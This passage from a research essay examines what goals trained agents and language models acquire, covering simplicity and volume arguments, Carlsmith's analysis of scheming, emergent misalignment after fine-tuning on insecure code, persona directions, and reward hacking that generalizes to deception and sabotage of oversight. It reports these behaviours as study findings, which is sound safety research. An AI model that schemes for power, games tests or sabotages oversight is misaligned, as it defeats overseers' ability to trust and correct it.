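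They also derive when an idealised learner should switch from a simple policy to a better but more complex one. The switch comes after n episodes, where

n/log n = (difference in complexity)/(difference in average regret).

The difference in complexity between heading for the corner and heading for the cheese is about 329 − 126 = 203. For different amounts of regret, the formula gives:

| Extra regret from heading for the corner | Episodes before the switch |
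|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 million |

Making the separating mazes ten times rarer cuts the extra regret to a tenth, which delays the switch by slightly more than a factor of ten. If the cheese is always in the corner, heading for the corner has no extra regret and the switch never happens. The learner in this calculation weighs all possible policies, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient descent resembles this learner.

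The tree-chopping agent in Shah and colleagues' experiments also replaced a simple goal. The researchers measured its "affinity" for trees, which is about 0 for an agent that moves at random and about 1 for an agent that chops as fast as it can. When the agent first became good at chopping, it had some affinity for trees even when only one, two or three remained. After the near-total deforestation, it learned to spare those last few trees, and later to wait until there were at least seven before chopping.

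Chopping any tree in reach is the lower-order habit because it doesn't depend on how many other trees there are. The agent learned it first, as premise 1 predicts. When the researchers changed the game so that trees couldn't grow back once all of them were gone, the agent still chopped them all down and then had no chance to learn anything better.

### Comparing the predictors

The best-supported predictor of which goal an agent learns is how often the intended goal and the proxy require different actions during training, because researchers have varied this frequency directly. With enough of these situations, agents learned the intended goal even when the proxy was much simpler. But when the two goals always require the same actions during training, this frequency doesn't help predict which one an agent will learn.

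In those cases, interaction order predicts the acquired goal best when one goal is the other with a variable left out, as with the corner and the cheese. It predicts worst when the choice is between two visible features. It doesn't distinguish the red channel from the green one or explain why crosses are so much stronger than diamonds, and when order is counted in pixels, it wrongly predicts that colour will beat crosses. Part of the problem may be that these predictions rely on counting inputs by hand. Brown and Young have published their code and data, so researchers could retrain the agents, measure the interactions in each network and check whether the strong features have lower orders than expected.

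Salience, as measured by the fitted strengths, predicts much more accurately. When Brown and Young tested their method on held-out training sequences, its loss was 0.153, compared with 0.151 on the sequences used for fitting. But the strengths have to be estimated from similar choices made by similar agents, whereas order can in principle be worked out before any training. The strengths also don't explain why agents learn some features more readily than others, and interaction order could still be one of the reasons.

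The random seed matters most when two features are about equally easy to learn, as with the two colour channels. It may also have affected the salience results, because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. The 96 agents with two stages were copies of the first 12, so a chance result in one of those 12 could have influenced nine of the 108 agents.

Training history matters a great deal, but the order of the stages adds little. Accounting for the earlier stage lowered the loss from 0.204 to 0.153, and also accounting for which stage came first lowered it only to 0.151. Order mattered more when the researchers fitted the method to agents trained in one stage and predicted the choices of agents trained in two. In that test, including the order reduced the loss from 0.202 to 0.185. Early goals lasted, consistent with premise 3, but mostly because later training gave the agents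 no reason to drop them. The experiments also changed the goal between stages, so they don't show what happens when an agent learns one feature slightly before another while training on a single goal, as in the argument about interaction order.

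## Simplicity arguments about goals in large language models

Interaction order may be one reason agents learn some goals more easily than others. A more general explanation is that training favours simple goals because more parameter settings produce them. People make this argument about large language models as well as small agents.

### The volume argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters than a complex one does.
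2. The remaining parameters can take any values, so more settings of the parameters produce the simple goal.
3. Gradient descent is more likely to end in a large region of good settings than in a small one.
4. So when several goals earn the same reward, training usually produces the simplest.

If a network has only three parameters, each between 0 and 1, every possible setting is a point in a cube. A goal that fixes one parameter corresponds to a flat sheet in the cube, and a goal that fixes two corresponds to a line. If each fixed parameter only has to be within 0.01 of its correct value, the sheet becomes a slab that fills 2% of the cube, and the line becomes a rod that fills 0.04%. A randomly chosen setting is therefore 50 times as likely to produce the simpler goal, which fixes only one parameter.

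The simplicity argument fits some behaviour in small agents. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right needs no parameters for locating the coin. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, an agent could have done about equally well in training by always collecting both items, by collecting shields only while monsters remained, or by collecting exactly five shields and then turning to apples. The agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. This looks most like the goal of always collecting both, which has the fewest conditions of the three.

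But the parameters encode a whole policy, not just a goal. The goal "win at chess" is short, but any policy that pursues it well is very complicated. Volume also doesn't reliably follow interaction order. For Transformers that handle inputs of any length, a theorem by Kövér and colleagues shows that copying the first bit has zero volume, even though its order is 1. The theorem doesn't rule out positive volume for majority, which has high-degree terms.

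Step 3 is the most doubtful, because gradient descent starts at one point and moves downhill rather than picking settings at random. The order in which a network learns things may therefore matter more than how many solutions of each kind exist. In the linear network with a frozen input, for example, the same settings fit the data wherever training starts, but the starting weights determine which of them training reaches. Brown and Young also trained agents in two stages and found that, after training on the same second goal, the agents' preferences differed depending on which goal they had learned first.

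A defender of the argument can reply by weighting each parameter setting by how likely it is at the start of training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which random parameters tended to produce simple functions. He is less impressed by the Levin bound, a related theorem that limits a function's probability to about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Carlsmith suspects that this is nearly trivial, because any probability distribution provides a code in which likely items have short codewords. For example, three bits are enough to identify a function that random parameters produce one time in eight, and ten bits are enough for one they produce one time in 1,024. The experiments avoid this circularity because Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity separately, by how far a function's outputs could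 be compressed.

### How much simpler one goal can be

Carlsmith's main subject is scheming, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Many long-term goals could motivate such a plan, so training could settle on the simplest of them. An AI that isn't scheming needs a goal more closely tied to what training rewards. Carlsmith estimates how much simpler a schemer's goal could be, measured by the number of parameters a goal takes up.

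Suppose a model with a trillion parameters has learned 10,000 or more concepts about as complex as honesty, and storing all of them takes no more than 1% of its parameters. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. Compared with a goal of honesty, a goal that needed only one parameter would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this overstates the saving, because a capable model has to understand honesty whatever its goal is, so the goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith doubts that real networks store goals as pointers, but he expects the differences to be very small in any case.

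Whether 50 parameters is a small difference depends on why simplicity matters. Carlsmith thinks the most plausible reason is that simpler goals free up parameters the model can use to earn more reward, and 50 extra parameters would hardly increase its reward. In the volume argument, however, fixing 50 more bits shrinks a goal's region by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

Carlsmith answers a similar worry about the number of possible scheming goals. If scheming goals outnumbered other goals by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, and each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps could overcome the imbalance. But this works only if training favors the rarer, non-scheming goals. Carlsmith thinks it might, because a schemer has to spend effort on its plans. In the mazes, pursuing red things takes no more effort than pursuing crosses and earns the same reward, so extra training steps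 wouldn't favor either goal.

If the simplicity of the final goal were all that mattered, a model might also acquire a goal unrelated to its training. Carlsmith's example is a model that acquires the goal of maximizing hydrogen because this is the simplest long-term goal it can represent, even though all its training concerned gold coins. He is sceptical of such predictions. Brown and Young's agents, at least, tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goals.

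Carlsmith also questions whether a bias towards simple explanations of the world would extend to goals. Such a bias helps a learner make predictions because real patterns tend to be simple. But unless some form of moral realism is correct, there are no "true goals" that a preference for simplicity would help to find. This removes one reason to expect simple goals but doesn't show that the bias is absent. The same training rule shapes a network's predictions and its goals, so a bias that exists because it helps with prediction could also affect goals. For an agent in a maze, what earns reward is also a factual question. A preference for simple answers would help if designers tend to write simple reward rules, but it could still lead to the wrong answer when red things and crosses fit the rewards equally well.

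### What pretraining changes

A language model learns many features by predicting text before it is fine-tuned on a particular behaviour. Sarcasm, for example, is a high-order feature of the tokens because it usually depends on many words together. But a pretrained model may represent it as a single direction in its internal activity. Later layers can then detect it with a weighted sum, which has order 1. As with the cross detector in the red-cross calculation, a feature's order in the raw input need not predict whether fine-tuning will pick it up.

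By the leap calculation, a network with 100 inputs needs about a million steps to learn a product of four of them. If an earlier layer already computes that product, it counts as a single input, and the network could learn to use it in about 100 steps.

Pretrained models seem to have such directions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o while the model processed pretraining text. They used it to divide the model's activity into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. Several features responded to sarcasm, and one, called the "toxic persona", responded to quotes from morally questionable characters. These features were often active across long stretches of text, on words with no obvious connection to the concept. This suggests that they depend on many tokens,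 though the researchers didn't measure interactions.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that represent who is speaking. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same response after two different descriptions of the speaker, one as reckless and the other as cautious. Any difference in the model's activations on the response therefore came from the description. For each of four topics, he summarized the differences with four directions out of a possible 5,120. The directions for different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

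How easily a model can extract a feature after pretraining helps predict whether it will use that feature after fine-tuning, as does the amount of evidence in the fine-tuning data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) credits these findings to Lovering and colleagues and reports the same bias toward more extractable features in reinforcement learning. Extractability is a kind of simplicity, but it depends on the particular pretrained model, so a high-order feature of the text can be easy to extract.

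Pretraining can also pass on an existing preference for simple features. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both features were highly predictive of the new label, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one.

With enough data, however, pretraining can produce the opposite preference. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentences whose labels could be predicted equally well from a linguistic feature or a surface feature, after checking that the model could learn each feature from unambiguous data. RoBERTa came to prefer linguistic features, but only after abundant pretraining. A surface feature such as the presence of one word has a low order in tokens, while a grammatical feature usually depends on how several words relate. The result is therefore hard to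 explain by a fixed preference for low-order interactions among tokens, though the study didn't measure order.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments on bad behaviour test more directly what pretrained models learn when the data are ambiguous. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf, it did so in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

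Betley and colleagues' training data fit both a narrow policy of misbehaving only when writing code and a broad policy of misbehaving everywhere. If topic counts as one variable, the broad policy has a lower interaction order because it ignores the topic. A preference for low orders therefore correctly predicts that misbehaviour will spread beyond code, but it wrongly predicts misbehaviour on every topic. Most of the model's answers to unrelated questions were still acceptable. The study measured how often the model misbehaved, not interaction order or any other kind of simplicity.

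A simplified calculation shows what else could control the spread. Suppose a model gives each question a score, where −1 means a helpful answer and +1 a harmful one. All scores start at −1, and fine-tuning raises the score of medical questions to +1. The score is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 for every question, and the second indicates the topic and is s for medical questions and −s for all others.

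Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value. If the weight on the common feature rises by c, the weight on the topic feature rises by cs. The score then rises by c(1 + s²) for medical questions and c(1 − s²) for others, so the share of the change that spreads to other questions is

(1 − s²)/(1 + s²).

| Strength of the topic feature, s | Share of the change that spreads | Final score of other questions |
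|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | +0.96 |
| 0.5 | 60% | +0.20 |
| 1 | 0% | −1 |

In every row, the broad policy ignores the topic and the narrow one depends on it, so interaction order can't explain why the results differ between rows. The results depend on how similar the two kinds of question are in their feature values. The formula measures this as the cosine similarity between those values, (1, s) and (1, −s).

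Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured a similar quantity in real models. They took 822 prompts from chatbot conversations and measured how far each was from the average fine-tuning prompt, using 1 minus the cosine similarity of the original model's internal activity. Another model then rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the fine-tuning average tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil rating. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

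These correlations probably overstate how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's best layer. In the three datasets of bad advice, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. In the insecure code dataset, closer prompts weren't more open-ended, but distance still predicted the ratings. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise reports more misalignment when training and test prompts have a similar functional structure, and when prompts leave room for coherent harmful answers. Distance in a model's activity compares two inputs, so it doesn't measure interaction order or the simplicity of a policy.

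### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions directly and found general misalignment much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, judging by the solutions' efficiency and stability. Efficiency and stability are other kinds of simplicity. Stability is close to the property the volume argument relies on, since a solution that still works after small changes to its parameters lies in a larger region of parameter settings that work.

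Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate varied during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower training loss and better behaviour on other topics. The differences between runs shrank as they collected more answers, and were probably mostly noise. This suggests that the broad solution doesn't depend on one learning-rate schedule, but all the runs started from the same model, and other changes to training might have a larger effect. The study didn't measure interaction order or the simplicity of the solutions.

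Nadaf tested one version of the volume argument, in which misaligned behaviour spreads because the loss is unusually flat in the relevant directions. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance. If it rose with the fourth power instead, the parameters could move 0.1 rather than 0.01 before the loss rose by 0.0001, ignoring constants. Nadaf measured an exponent of 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones. The loss curved nearly seven times as steeply in the persona directions as in the random ones, so flatness doesn't explain the spread in this model. But Nadaf measured the model before fine-tuning, and the broadly misaligned solution could still lie in a large region further away.

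Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining makes broad misalignment easy to learn. If a model has already learned to imitate characters who give bad advice, strengthening such a character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely and also brings out the character's other behaviour. Their reinforcement learning results gave some support for this. Rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect advice was enough to produce broad misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. The researchers took this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify" because the model already represents it. This is a claim about description length, which they didn't measure.

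They did show that adding the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and that subtracting it from misaligned models' activations made such answers less common. The direction was also more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, too few for misaligned answers to appear in the tests. But OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), notes that subtracting the direction almost completely corrected the model trained on insecure code but not the one trained on bad legal advice.

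Nadaf blocked the persona directions throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, blocking the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that these directions are responsible only for the spread of misalignment beyond that behaviour. In a separate comparison, his models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-4o, a larger model.

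Li and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. A fine-tuned model's answers became less evil with distance from the fine-tuning data, but the answers of a model instructed to behave like an evil character did not. Directions extracted from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. These results are evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but they are compatible with a milder account in which many topics share a persona feature and fine-tuning activates it more on some prompts than others, much as happens with the common and topic features in the calculation above.

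The broad solution can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored almost normal behaviour in the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code. This suggests that the misaligned behaviour hadn't replaced what the model learned earlier, though it doesn't show whether the earlier behaviour returned because the model learned it first. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained the rapid recovery in its own experiments. After the researchers removed those differences, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

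### Reward hacking that generalizes

In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a flaw in how success is measured, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack in the company's coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

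They made three hacks possible in a set of programming problems. Some models read about the hacks in their instructions, which also told them not to use them. Others learned about the hacks from some 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, before reinforcement learning began. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, while neither of the GPT-OSS models did. The Olmo runs gave these results:

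| Model and run | Overall misalignment score | Score on the "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from this one test, so the misalignment was less general than the overall scores suggest. Hacking also wasn't the only cause, because the documents made Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't found. In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and saw no misalignment on their main evaluation, but the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

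A hack that makes any test pass works regardless of the problem, so it has order 0 as a function of the problem. But the fact that the models learned it isn't evidence of a bias toward low-order functions, because hacking earned reward on problems they couldn't solve honestly. Inductive bias matters more for how the models then behaved in situations where training hadn't rewarded hacking. Golechha and colleagues measured rates of hacking and misalignment in those situations, but didn't measure interaction order or any other kind of simplicity.

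Researchers could measure the order of feature interactions in these models with methods such as *SPEX*, which finds interactions in texts of about a thousand words. They would hide parts of a prompt and record how the probability of a harmful answer changes. Words that reveal the topic, both alone and in combination with the rest of the prompt, should strongly affect that probability in a narrowly misaligned model and affect it much less in a broadly misaligned one.
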